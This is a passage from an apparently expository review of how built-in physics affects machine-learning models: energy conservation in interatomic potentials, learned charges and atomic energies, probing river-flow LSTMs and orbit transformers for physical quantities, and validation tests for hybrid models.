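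But small errors in direct forces can add up. For example, a ball might circle on a table, held by a spring that pulls it towards the centre with force kr, where r is the radius of the circle. Suppose a network predicts this pull correctly but adds a push along the ball's path, 1% as strong, that no energy function could produce. In one lap the push does 0.01kr × 2πr of work, or about 0.063kr². The ball's total energy is kr², so a 1% error in the force adds about 6% to the energy on every lap.

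Bigi and colleagues measure this fault on a scale from 0, for forces that come entirely from an energy, to 1, for forces with no such component. The value is 0.01 in the example of the ball. For direct models of liquid water, it ranged from 0.004, for a model trained on water, to 0.032. The general-purpose model ORB scored 0.015.

The team then simulated water at 300 kelvin without adding or removing heat. The model that derived its forces from an energy kept the temperature steady. The direct model trained on water heated it by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and ORB heated it ten times faster. Yet the two water models had fairly close average force errors, 24.8 and 19.4 thousandths of an eV (meV) per Å.

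A thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities, can hold the temperature down but also hide the problem. When a strong thermostat acted on each atom separately, the temperature was right but the molecules diffused about five times too slowly. A thermostat that acted on all atoms together disturbed the motion less and kept the average temperature within 0.3 degrees of the target. That average hid errors in both elements, as the oxygen atoms were 9.9 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4.4 degrees too cold.

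### Energy conservation as a test

Even a potential that derives its forces from an energy can gain or lose energy in a simulation, because the simulation moves the atoms in finite steps. The error stays small only if the energy changes smoothly with the atoms' positions. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) therefore propose testing whether potentials conserve energy in simulations. They trained several versions of their model, eSEN, on the same inorganic crystals, changing one design choice at a time, and then simulated materials outside the training data for 100 picoseconds.

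| Version of eSEN | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) | Conserved energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.02 | 43.96 | yes |
| Forces predicted directly | 18.66 | 43.62 | no |
| Limited number of neighbours | 17.30 | 44.11 | no |
| No smooth cutoff | 17.60 | 44.69 | no |

The version with limited neighbours uses only a fixed number of the nearest atoms, so its energy jumps when one atom replaces another on the list. In the version without a smooth cutoff, the energy changes too abruptly when an atom crosses the edge of the neighbourhood. The errors on held-out data barely distinguish the four versions, and the direct model has the lowest force error. Errors on held-out data were more informative for organic molecules, where the force error was 10.98 meV/Å for the direct model and 6.36 meV/Å for the standard model.

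Unlike a mass-conserving LSTM, which can't fail a mass-balance test, a potential with built-in energy conservation can fail an energy-drift test. Passing is therefore evidence about the model, though more about its smoothness than about the conservation law itself. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) reports that training also matters. A fully trained potential for silicon drifted by only thousandths of a meV per atom per picosecond, while a version saved before training had converged drifted more than a hundred times as fast.

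Fu and colleagues also found that, among models that conserve energy, those with lower energy errors on held-out data tended to predict vibrations and heat conduction better. The relation was looser across all models, because some direct models had low errors but predicted these properties poorly. This is the strongest evidence in the field that built-in physics makes validation easier, although it comes from a modest number of models trained on one data set.

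Vibrations are a demanding test because they depend on how the forces change as atoms move, which the average force error hardly reflects. Heat conduction also depends on how that rate of change varies. *MatCalc* (2026), a benchmark for materials models, compares two versions of ORB trained on the same data, one that predicts forces directly and one that derives them from a predicted energy. Their errors for heat capacity were the same. For thermal conductivity, the direct version's error on a logarithmic scale was six times as large, and its typical prediction was 60% of the reference value. Another direct model typically predicted 11% of the reference value. In simulated silicon, the energy of direct ORB rose by 4.5 meV per atom per picosecond, enough to warm the solid by roughly 17 degrees each picosecond, while the other version's energy drifted by less than 0.0001 meV per atom per picosecond.

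Checks like these need no new quantum calculations. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, collected fourteen of them and applied them to 64 pretrained potentials. All 64 have small published errors on held-out data, but their overall scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The direct models failed all four tests of whether energy, forces and stresses are consistent with each other. ORB-v3 gives the cleanest comparison because its direct and energy-based versions share the same main network. On one of the four tests, the direct version scored 0.21 and the energy-based version scored 0.82.

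A high score shows only that a model is consistent with itself. Hänseroth and Dreßler also scored the Lennard-Jones potential, a formula with two constants that describes noble gases well. On test structures made of ten elements, including carbon and silicon, it scored 0.99, higher than any of the networks. Yet it cannot describe the directional bonds that hold carbon and silicon together. The tests are still good at finding faults. When the team trained one potential further on a specific material, its errors against quantum calculations fell, but its scores got worse and simulations with it eventually failed.

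Direct forces are still useful in combination with energy-based ones. Fu and colleagues first trained a model to predict forces directly, then continued training it with forces derived from the energy instead. This cut the training time by 40%. Bigi and colleagues trained one network to produce both kinds of force. They used the direct forces for most steps of a simulation and corrected them with the energy-based ones every eighth step. The results were practically indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-based simulation, and the simulation took about 20% longer than with direct forces alone.

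### Learning rotation from examples

Giving up built-in rotational symmetry has done much less harm. Developers of such models train them on randomly rotated copies of each structure, so that the network learns from examples that orientation doesn't matter. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) estimates how many orientations this takes. If the farthest important neighbour is 4 Å away and the network needs an example for every 0.1 Å on a sphere of that radius, the number is

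4π × 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000.

A network can learn rotational symmetry from rotated copies of its training data, especially because large data sets already contain similar surroundings in many orientations. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error from using random copies shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. No simple set of altered copies can teach a network to conserve energy, because conservation concerns how the forces change from one arrangement of atoms to the next.

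Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured how well a network had learned symmetries that were not built into it. They trained PET, the architecture from the water simulations, on a varied set of molecules and materials. They then gave it each test structure in many orientations, rotated the predictions back to a common orientation and measured how much they still differed. Predictions from a model with exact symmetry would not differ. The typical spread was 10% of the model's total error for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for stresses.

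The energies did best partly because the untrained network already favoured outputs that don't depend on direction. Its force predictions also lacked direction for about the first 20 passes through the training data, then suddenly acquired it. Learning an energy and differentiating it is therefore easier than predicting forces directly.

On the rotation test of Hänseroth and Dreßler, models with built-in symmetry mostly scored above 0.98, while the PET and ORB models scored close to zero. The low scores are consistent with the small spread because the score is exp(−d/0.001), where d is the relative deviation, and a deviation of 1% gives 0.00005. A model can therefore score close to zero even when its deviation is much smaller than its other errors.

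Learned symmetry has one small advantage for validation. If a model assigns energies 2 meV apart to the same molecule in two orientations, at least one of them must be wrong by 1 meV or more, and finding this out takes no quantum calculation. A model with built-in symmetry gives the same energy in both orientations, so this check can't reveal its errors. But in the PET model the spread across orientations was only a tenth of the typical energy error, so the check would miss most of the error.

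### The energy of a single atom

No experiment measures the energy of one atom within a molecule. If a molecule of two atoms, A and B, has a total energy of −10 eV, a model may assign −5 eV to each, −2 eV to A and −8 eV to B, or +3 eV to A and −13 eV to B. All three splits give the same total and the same forces. The forces are the same even if the split changes as the atoms move apart, because any energy added to A is subtracted from B.

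Researchers still use these atomic energies, for example to find the least stable atoms in a disordered material or to calculate heat conduction. *Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models* (Chong, Grasselli and colleagues, 2023) examines how far the training data determine them. In gallium arsenide, if every training structure contains as many gallium as arsenic atoms, a model can add 1 eV to every gallium atom and subtract 1 eV from every arsenic atom without changing the total energy of any training structure. The same shift would change the total energy of a structure with three gallium atoms and one arsenic atom by 2 eV, so including such structures in the training data rules it out.

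Their measure, local prediction rigidity, is the answer to a simple experiment. Shift the model's energy for one atom by a small amount ε, let the rest of the model readjust, and see how much the training error rises:

new error = old error + ½ × rigidity × ε²

If the other atoms can compensate for the shift, the rigidity is close to zero and the atom's energy is arbitrary. Loman and Baker tested their decay rate in a similar way.

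In amorphous silicon, most atoms have four neighbours, but a few have more or fewer. Chong and colleagues found that when the training set contained none of these defects, the model's energies for atoms at defects were poorly determined. Replacing 10% of the training structures with defective ones reduced the uncertainty of a single atom's energy by up to 112 meV. The error in the total energy of structures with defects was only 3 to 6 meV per atom, so an accurate total energy does not show that the energies of individual atoms are accurate.

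All atoms in a perfect diamond have identical surroundings, so each must have an equal share of the total energy, which determines its energy exactly. In models of amorphous carbon, replacing just 1% of the training structures with diamond, graphite and stretched versions of them raised the rigidity by 36% on average for the 200 most similar atoms tested, while the test error rose from 12% to at most 14%. High rigidity means that the data and the form of the model leave little room for a different split of the energy among atoms, but it doesn't show that the split is correct.

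How a model splits up the energy also depends on the model's form. Chong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Body-Order Paradox of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, studied a related split, in which the energy is a sum of contributions from single atoms, pairs, triples and so on. After training on clusters of hydrogen atoms, each type of model split the energy differently, and the split also depended on the data. The results for noble gases are more favourable. *Emergence of Accurate Atomic Energies from Machine Learned Noble Gas Potentials* (2024) defines local energies independently of the networks and finds that models trained only on total energies reproduce them well.

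### Supplying the missing labels

Researchers can also train a network directly on atomic energies, as PhyNet's designers did with pressures. Shimamura and Nomura (2026), in *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms*, took their labels from a scheme called interacting quantum atoms. It divides a molecule's space into one region per atom and calculates an energy within each region and between each pair of regions. Their network likewise outputs one energy for each atom and one for each pair of nearby atoms.

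They first trained it only on total energies and forces. Its force error was 0.082 eV/Å, as good as that of an ordinary potential, but the atomic energies differed from the labels by 12.3 eV on average. Then they added the atomic labels, though not the pair labels, to the training. For three atoms in one molecule the results were as follows, in eV relative to isolated atoms:

| Atom | Label | Trained on totals and forces | Atomic labels added |
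|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 5.7 | −4.9 | 5.6 |
| Carbon | 16.9 | −5.0 | 16.3 |
| Oxygen | 5.8 | −3.3 | 5.9 |

With the labels, the average error in the atomic energies fell to 0.22 eV, and the force error was only 0.084 eV/Å. The pair energies, which had no labels, now correlated with their reference values at 0.93, although their average error was still 2.1 eV. Once the atomic energies were fixed, the pairs had to account for the rest of the total. Giving the atomic labels a much larger weight made the atomic energies even more accurate but doubled the force error.

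The 12.3 eV figure measures disagreement with a convention. Shimamura and Nomura stress that a molecule's total energy is well defined but that dividing it up requires an additional rule, and a different rule would give different labels. Training can make a model follow a chosen rule but can't show that the rule is right. A wrong pressure in PhyNet, by contrast, would be wrong under any convention.

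### Charges that nobody supplied

Electric charges are a better candidate for a meaningful inner quantity, because they have effects that the rest of the model can't imitate. Two charged molecules 10 Å apart attract each other, but neither lies within the other's 5 Å neighbourhood, so a sum of local energies misses the attraction. A method called latent Ewald summation adds it. A network computes a charge q for each atom from its surroundings, and the model adds the electrostatic energy of all pairs. At large distances this is

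energy of a pair = 14.4 × q₁q₂ / r,

in eV, with charges in units of the proton's charge (e) and the distance r in Å. Charges of +1 and −1 at 10 Å contribute −1.44 eV. The local networks can compensate for wrong charges at short range, but not at this distance.

The model is trained only on energies and forces, so its charges are never fitted to reference values. Kim, King and colleagues (2024), in *Learning charges and long-range interactions from energies and forces*, first tested these charges on systems whose true charges were known. In a simulated gas of 128 particles, half with charge +1 and half with −1, ten training configurations were enough to recover the charges almost exactly. In simulated salt water with fixed charges, it took a few hundred configurations. For two organic molecules with true charges of +1 and −1, the model gave +1.09 and −0.83.

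Atoms in molecules don't have unique charges, because their electrons overlap and chemists must choose how to divide them. But a molecule's dipole moment, the sum of each charge times its position, can be measured. Kim and colleagues trained a model on small protein fragments and compared its dipoles with quantum calculations for fragments it had not seen. They matched closely, with an R² of 0.993 and an average error of 0.089 e·Å, compared with 0.063 e·Å for charges derived from the quantum electron density. For the quadrupole moment, which weights the charges by the square of their positions, the R² was 0.954.

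The model's charges on individual atoms differed noticeably from those derived from the electron density, although both sets gave good dipoles. This is possible because different charges can give the same dipole. For three atoms in a row at 0, 1 and 2 Å, charges of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 give a dipole of 1 e·Å, and so do charges of 0, −1 and +1. Their quadrupoles differ (2 and 3 e·Å²), so further measurements narrow the choice. A good dipole is therefore much stronger evidence for the model's overall distribution of charge than for the charge on any one atom.

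A harder test is the Born effective charge, which describes how the dipole changes when a single atom moves. Ibrahim (2026), in *Exact periodic electrostatics for latent-charge machine-learning potentials*, reports that charges learned this way reproduce it after rescaling by a single factor for the whole material. This factor depends on how strongly the electrons screen electric fields. According to *Scalar machine learning of tensorial quantities* (2026), energies do contain this long-range information, but the physical meaning of the individual charges is doubtful, because the short-range part of the model will compensate for any unphysical division of charge among neighbouring atoms.

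Ibrahim works out which properties of the charges can't be determined from energies and forces. Reversing every charge changes no product q₁q₂, so a neutral system doesn't determine the overall sign. Chemists can correct that easily, since they know that the hydrogen in water is positive. The scale is only weakly determined, because the small systems used in training contain few widely separated charges. The division of charge among neighbouring atoms is undetermined for the reason just given. A sum of local charges also can't represent a total that depends on the system as a whole.

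The last problem appears in clusters of table salt. A cluster of nine sodium and eight chlorine atoms has a total charge of +1, and removing a neutral sodium atom leaves that total unchanged. Ibrahim's model without a constraint on the total predicted about +0.2 before the removal and −0.8 after it. The total fell by about one unit because each predicted charge depends only on nearby atoms. This mistake was hard to detect from the model's energy error, which was 0.58 meV per atom, far lower than the 1.44 of a model without charges. Kim and colleagues had found it unnecessary to fix the total, because their charges usually added up to about the right value. Ibrahim's version describes each atom's surroundings differently and was trained differently, which may partly explain the different results.

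Ibrahim then built the total charge into the model by subtracting any surplus equally from all the atoms. The total became exactly +1 and the energy error fell to 0.42 meV per atom, but the charges on individual atoms were still wrong. Some chlorine atoms had a positive charge, which chemists would question, and the clusters' dipoles pointed in the opposite direction to those from a standard method of dividing the electrons among the atoms.

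Results were better for water, where models trained with and without the fixed total learned the same pattern of charges, apart from the overall sign and scale. But fixing the total for a whole box of water doesn't keep each molecule neutral. In simulations, the charge of a molecule fluctuated by about 0.04 e, and these fluctuations accounted for most of the screening of electric fields over long distances. The training boxes were only 12 Å wide, too small to constrain that behaviour. Ibrahim suggests fixing the charge of each molecule separately, or letting neighbouring atoms exchange equal and opposite amounts of charge, but has not yet tested either.

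## Can the same quantities be read from networks without built-in physics?

An ordinary network's internal values may contain information about soil moisture even if no node is labelled "soil moisture", and researchers have methods to look for it after training. A built-in label adds less when these methods work well.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model trained to read a known quantity from the internal values of another network. The researcher first trains the main network on its own task and then leaves it unchanged. Next they run it on many examples, record its internal values, pair each record with a measurement or estimate of the quantity, and fit the probe to these pairs. For a river LSTM with 64 memory cells, a linear probe is

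soil moisture ≈ b + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + β₆₄c₆₄,

where the c's are the contents of the memory cells on a given day, and fitting sets b and the β's. Researchers usually prefer a simple probe, because a powerful one might calculate soil moisture itself from weather that the LSTM merely remembers.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network with two memory cells predicts river flow as 2c₁, while c₂ follows soil moisture. A probe could read soil moisture perfectly from c₂, yet setting c₂ to zero would leave the predicted flow unchanged. Finding out whether a network uses an internal value requires changing that value and seeing whether the prediction changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes this point about language models.

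### Soil moisture in an LSTM trained on river flow

In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM to predict the flow of 669 British rivers from daily weather and fixed attributes of each basin. The training data contained no soil moisture or snow. They then fitted linear probes to soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions, with one probe per soil layer across all basins. The median correlations were 0.85 for the top 7 cm, 0.90 for 7 to 28 cm, 0.89 for 28 to 100 cm and 0.77 for the deepest layer.

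In one control, they paired each basin's soil moisture with the LSTM's memory for a different basin and refitted the probe, and the correlation for the 7 to 28 cm layer fell from 0.90 to 0.76. In a second control, they shifted the memory by 180 days, and the correlation fell to 0.26. The memory therefore contains information specific to the basin and day. But the correlation of 0.76 with the wrong basin's memory shows that much of the score comes from weather that British basins share.

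The snow signal was harder to find. A probe fitted to all the basins ended with every weight at zero, because only 33 of them get much snow. A probe fitted to only those 33 reached a median correlation of 0.84 with ERA5-Land's snow depth. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in snow that the probe describes, about 71%, but Lees and colleagues report it as 84%.

The soil moisture probes got the timing right but not the amounts. In basins much wetter or drier than average, the predictions moved up and down around the national average. Giving the probe the basin's identity as an input solved this, but then each basin's average came from ERA5-Land, not the LSTM. Using a small neural network as the probe also reduced the error, without the basin's identity, so the memory may hold the amounts in a form that a linear probe can't read. Lees and colleagues caution that more complex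 probes are also more likely to find patterns that aren't there.

ERA5-Land is itself a model, so they repeated the test with satellite estimates of soil moisture and got a median correlation of 0.64. The two datasets correlate with each other at only 0.50 in the median basin, so neither is a reliable reference.

Lees and colleagues conclude that the LSTM has learned a physically realistic route from weather to river flow. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because an LSTM has to store information about past rain and evaporation to predict river flow, and a weighted sum of the two is already close to soil moisture. Probing an LSTM with random weights would show how much of the 0.90 comes from training.

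### Probe or named store

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues later compared this probe with their hybrid river model on the same basins and years. The median correlation with ERA5-Land was 0.90 for the probe and 0.86 for the hybrid's soil store. Both did about equally well in the basins with high correlations, and the probe's advantage came from the basins where the hybrid did badly. They attribute this, like the hybrid's worst flow predictions, to errors in the weather data.

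The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on ERA5-Land and then scored against it, while the hybrid received no soil data. Overfitting is a smaller concern, since a linear probe has 65 parameters and the record contains millions of daily values. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues say the main difference between the two is that the hybrid needs no soil data, but accept that this is often a small advantage because a linear probe needs so few measurements.

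A gap of 0.04 also means little on a test where the hybrid with a nonsensical structure did almost as well as the one with a realistic structure.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Orbits are a cleaner test because the true law is known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. The 109-million-parameter network predicted the next position by choosing among 7,000 possible values for each coordinate. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

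Vafa and colleagues tested how the network learned a new task. They didn't use a probe, because a probe can't show which of several readable quantities a network uses. The force of gravity depends on the masses and relative positions of the bodies, and a planet's next position depends on these and on the velocities. If the network predicts orbits by working out these quantities, it should learn to predict forces from a few examples.

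They fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, but its force predictions at the other points were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated one-planet systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. They did this for five separate samples of systems.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
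|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance r. The formulas probably aren't laws that the network follows, because a search that is allowed to use sines and cosines will return something like this whenever the numbers fit no simple formula. The search itself worked, since it found Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a simple method that looked up the most similar known cases by their true masses, positions and velocities.

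A planet's own mass can't be worked out from its orbit, which could make the test unfair, but the design largely avoids this problem. In the first test, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each system was 1, which removes the mass. In the second, the training data included two forces from every test system, enough to determine the constant factor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the formula was again wrong, m₁/exp(r). The lookup method had an advantage because it received the masses directly.

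The solar-system graph network of Lemos and colleagues did yield Newton's law, but they had built his second and third laws into it.

### Why the force was missing

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the 7,000 coordinate values. The network starts out treating these as unrelated symbols, so that 3.01 is no closer to 3.02 than to 40. When they probed the trained network's representation of the coordinates, they found an R² of only 0.86. A network that doesn't represent positions accurately can't calculate distances well, let alone their inverse squares.

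They trained smaller transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then probed for the force and the parameters of the planet's elliptical orbit.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

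next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only two past positions must compute the acceleration to predict the next one. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The networks given more past positions predicted the orbits more accurately, so choosing the most accurate one would have meant choosing a network from which the force is harder to read.

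Limiting the network to two positions is a mild form of built-in physics, because its predictions can then depend only on the present position and velocity.

Their result has two limits. First, every simulated sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. That makes the force easier to read than in the solar systems of Vafa and colleagues, and it may explain why even the weaker scores are about 0.9. Second, the evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that these networks would apply the force to a new task. Liu and colleagues add that researchers must know in advance what a probe should look for.

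### Strengthening a hurricane from the inside

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of patterns, called features, without labels. It rewrites the values in one layer of the original network as a sum of a few of these features. A person then looks at when and where each feature is active and tries to name it.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied a sparse autoencoder to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model trained on 40 years of weather records. GraphCast divides the globe into 40,962 points, and each layer holds 512 numbers per point. The autoencoder rebuilt these numbers for a middle layer using at most 32 of its 4,096 features for each point.

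One feature was active mainly at tropical cyclones. Used as a cyclone detector, it scored 0.48 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed storms and false alarms, while the best single node scored 0.01. Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. When MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the analysis on a GraphCast with random weights, they again found features with daily and yearly cycles, so such cycles alone aren't evidence of learning. But the random network's features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's followed the weather much more closely.

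To test whether the cyclone feature affects the forecast, they then ran a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida from August 2021 and multiplied the feature at every step by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Larger factors gave stronger winds and lower pressure at the centre, and smaller ones gave a weaker storm. The storm kept roughly the same path and still died out over land, except at the largest factor, where it grew without limit.

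Stronger winds alone would not make the change physical. Around the eye of a cyclone, the force from the pressure difference roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis effects:

pressure force per kilogram = v²/r + f v,

where v is the wind speed around the eye, r the distance from it and f a number that depends on latitude. At 50 km from the eye and Ida's latitude, raising the wind from 50 to 60 metres per second requires a pressure force about 42% larger. For the moderate factors, the altered forecasts kept this balance. They also came close to conserving mass and to balancing the weight of the air against the vertical change in pressure.

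This is the best evidence that a quantity found after training can behave as physics requires, but it doesn't quite establish that the feature itself represents a cyclone physically. GraphCast learned from weather that always approximately obeys these balances, so its later layers might restore them after almost any moderate disturbance. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility but don't resolve it.

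*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) extends the test to seven storms. Amplifying a feature linked to convection, the rise of warm moist air, cut the error in the storms' central pressure by a median of 51%, and changing a feature linked to low-level rotation cut it by 42%. These figures use the best factor for each storm, which a forecaster could not know beforehand, so they show that the features control storm strength but not that using them would improve forecasts. The paper also reports features that matter for forecast accuracy but have no physical meaning, because they only reflect the layout of GraphCast's grid points.

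### Vortices in a general model of physics

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on simulations of nineteen kinds of physical system, including fluids, plasmas and sound. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) recorded the values in its last layer before the output, averaged them separately for flows with vortices and for smooth flows, and subtracted the smooth-flow average from the vortex average. Subtracting this difference from the layer's values during a prediction made vortices disappear.

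That is weak evidence by itself, because Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next, and an intervention that stopped all change would also leave the smooth starting flow in place. Fear and colleagues therefore also added the difference to a smooth flow, and vortices formed. Differences calculated the same way made a flow more or less diffuse, or made it develop faster or slower.

The vortex difference also worked in other systems. It increased rotation in colliding gases, mostly at shock fronts, where real vortices tend to form. In a simulated chemical reaction, it turned moving spots into spirals. The reaction result is an impressive demonstration of control, but it counts against calling the quantity "vorticity". Vorticity is the local rotation of a fluid's velocity, and the reaction model contains no moving fluid, so the difference may represent something more like "spiral pattern".

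Other results also didn't look like a change in a physical quantity. Subtracting the vortex difference from a smooth flow should have flattened the pressure field, but in one version it swapped high and low pressure. Averaging the difference over space fixed this but produced smaller vortices. When a flow was far from forming vortices naturally, the intervention had to be so strong that the velocity and pressure fields became unphysical. Fear and colleagues judged the results by how the fields looked, and call it an open problem whether the altered flows are physical.

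Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, searched Walrus with a sparse autoencoder and found much less order. They looked for features that follow enstrophy, the total squared vorticity of a flow. The best of 22,528 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with it over time. But about 10% of the features, more than 2,000, exceeded a threshold set using randomly shuffled data, so the correlation did little to distinguish any one feature. Some features marked similar places in two different simulations at an early step, but the match disappeared as the flows developed.

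Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied a middle layer and Fear and colleagues studied the last one, so the two results don't contradict each other. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also say that the problem might lie in the autoencoder rather than in Walrus. Still, someone who had seen only the early step of those simulations could easily have given the features physical names.

Tests that only check for changes inside the network are even weaker. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) shifts a video network's internal values towards or away from physically plausible events, but leaves for future work whether this would change the resulting video.

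### What a built-in label adds

A hybrid model can estimate a quantity without measurements of it. This matters little for soil moisture, since global estimates exist. It matters more for water deep underground, but nobody can check the model's estimates there.

The label also determines, before training, which number to examine. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald had to search thousands of features, and in a search that large some will match a physical quantity by chance.

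The clearest benefit of built-in physics is that the equations show how the prediction depends on the named quantity. In the one-bucket model, a reader can calculate how much water extra storage adds to the river without running the model. For GraphCast's cyclone feature, finding the relation took repeated forecasts, and the relation broke down at the largest factor. The benefit is weaker when an LSTM resets the bucket's emptying time every day.

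Built-in labels don't make the values more accurate. Where measurements exist, an ordinary network with a probe competes well with a hybrid, and in the British rivers its estimates were slightly closer to ERA5-Land than those of the hybrid's named soil store. Designers could narrow that gap by training the soil store on the same data, but the store would then no longer be independent of soil measurements.

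## How can one test whether the built-in physics is doing its job?

A good forecast is weak evidence that a model's inner quantities are right, so those quantities need separate tests. Engineers who work with conventional simulators have long distinguished verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that those equations are right for the real system. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) adapts both to machine learning in 16 recommendations. These include recovering known parameter values from artificial data, repeating training from different random starts, validating on data not used in training, and comparing the model with alternatives. The last recommendation is to support any claim of better interpretability with quantitative evidence, though Jakeman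 and colleagues leave the criteria to each research community.

Their example is a glacier in Greenland. A modeller first checks the program on simple cases with known solutions, then fits the model to today's surface speeds. Next, the modeller checks whether the model reproduces the past decade's movement of the line where the ice begins to float, and only after that predicts the glacier's mass in 2100. There is less evidence at each step. The same order suits tests of the quantities inside a network, starting with artificial data, where the modeller knows every true value.

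### Recovering known values

A researcher can pick parameter values, run the physical model to produce artificial data, train the hybrid on these data and compare the learned values with the chosen ones. If the hybrid can't recover the chosen values from clean data that its own equations produced, there is no reason to trust the values it learns from a real river's data.

The simulator that produces the data needs checking first. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on two simulated systems of charged particles and one of shallow water. Before training, they tested whether the simulators conserved energy over the whole test period. They found two faults in the numerical integration and a spurious force, which would later have looked like instability in the learned models.

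Recovering known parameter values from artificial data shows only that they can be recovered from similar data. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) show this in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*. In their model of human learning, a student's mastery of a topic behaves much like water in a leaky bucket, rising with practice and draining away at a forgetting rate. They recovered the parameters to machine precision from artificial data that included rest periods and spells of practice on one topic at a time. Real school records lack such a schedule. When they simulated students who followed the schedule in the real records and forgot every topic at the same rate, the fitted forgetting rates were still higher for harder topics.

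The reason is visible in the equations. Under steady practice, mastery settles at

mastery = a / (a + forgetting rate),

where a is the rate of learning. With a = 1, a forgetting rate of 0.25 gives a mastery of 0.8 and a rate of 1 gives 0.5. Training can therefore assign a high forgetting rate to any topic that students often get wrong, whether or not they forget it. Artificial data should thus have the same inputs, gaps and noise as the real data. Even then, the test leaves open whether the real system follows the equations, as O'Hagan's machine with friction did not.

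### Comparing untrained variables with measurements

Nobody knows the true parameters of a real system, but researchers can sometimes compare a model's output with measurements of a quantity it was not trained on. A match supports the accuracy claim only if a wrong model would have failed the comparison. The soil moisture test for British rivers didn't meet this condition, because a model with its stores in an impossible order also passed.

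Kostanian and Beklaryan found a similar false success. The forgetting rates they estimated from real school records correlated at 0.83 with topic difficulty, which many researchers would accept as evidence that the rates are real. But the correlation persisted when they scrambled the order of events, which destroys the information about forgetting, and when they removed the real times between answers. A statistical model about thirty years old matched the correlation, and a single forgetting rate shared by all topics predicted the answers just as accurately. Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend that anyone who calls a parameter interpretable at least test it on scrambled data and against a simple rival model.

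For soil moisture, the equivalent of scrambling would be to compare a model's store with measurements from the same dates in another year. Any correlation that remains comes from the seasons. The comparison should cover amounts as well as timing.

### Removing the physics

If the built-in physics gives a network's internal quantities their meaning, they should lose that meaning when the network is retrained without the physics. *PINP* (2025) reports this for a network that predicts fluid flow and estimates velocity and pressure as intermediate quantities. When retrained without its physical constraints, the network predicted less accurately, and its velocity and pressure estimates no longer had real physical significance.

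Removing one part of the built-in physics at a time is a more informative test. The networks of Wang and colleagues have an energy-conserving core and an outlet that can remove energy but never add it. Without the outlet, the model couldn't fit a system that loses energy. When the outlet could also add energy, the model learned a slightly negative energy loss for a system that conserves energy, so it was creating energy, an error that the one-way restriction prevents.

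Such comparisons are often missing or too easy. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of environmental studies, 37.8% of which did not compare their model with any other machine-learning method. They also cite a survey of 76 papers on fluid equations, 79% of which claimed an advantage over standard methods by comparing against weak baselines.

A score that barely changes when a physical rule is added also doesn't show that the rule is right, because the variable it constrains may hardly matter. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) explains this by comparing the rule with leaving the variable out. Suppose the rule is that the prediction must never fall when a variable x rises. A model that ignores x obeys this rule, so at worst the rule makes the model discard x. If leaving out x raises the best achievable error from 10% to 10.4%, then even a rule that gets the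 effect of x backwards raises it by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The opposite control replaces the physics with a deliberately wrong version. In the British rivers, the implausible NonSense model predicted flow almost as well as the realistic one when an LSTM set its parameters, so the wrong structure couldn't be detected from the score.

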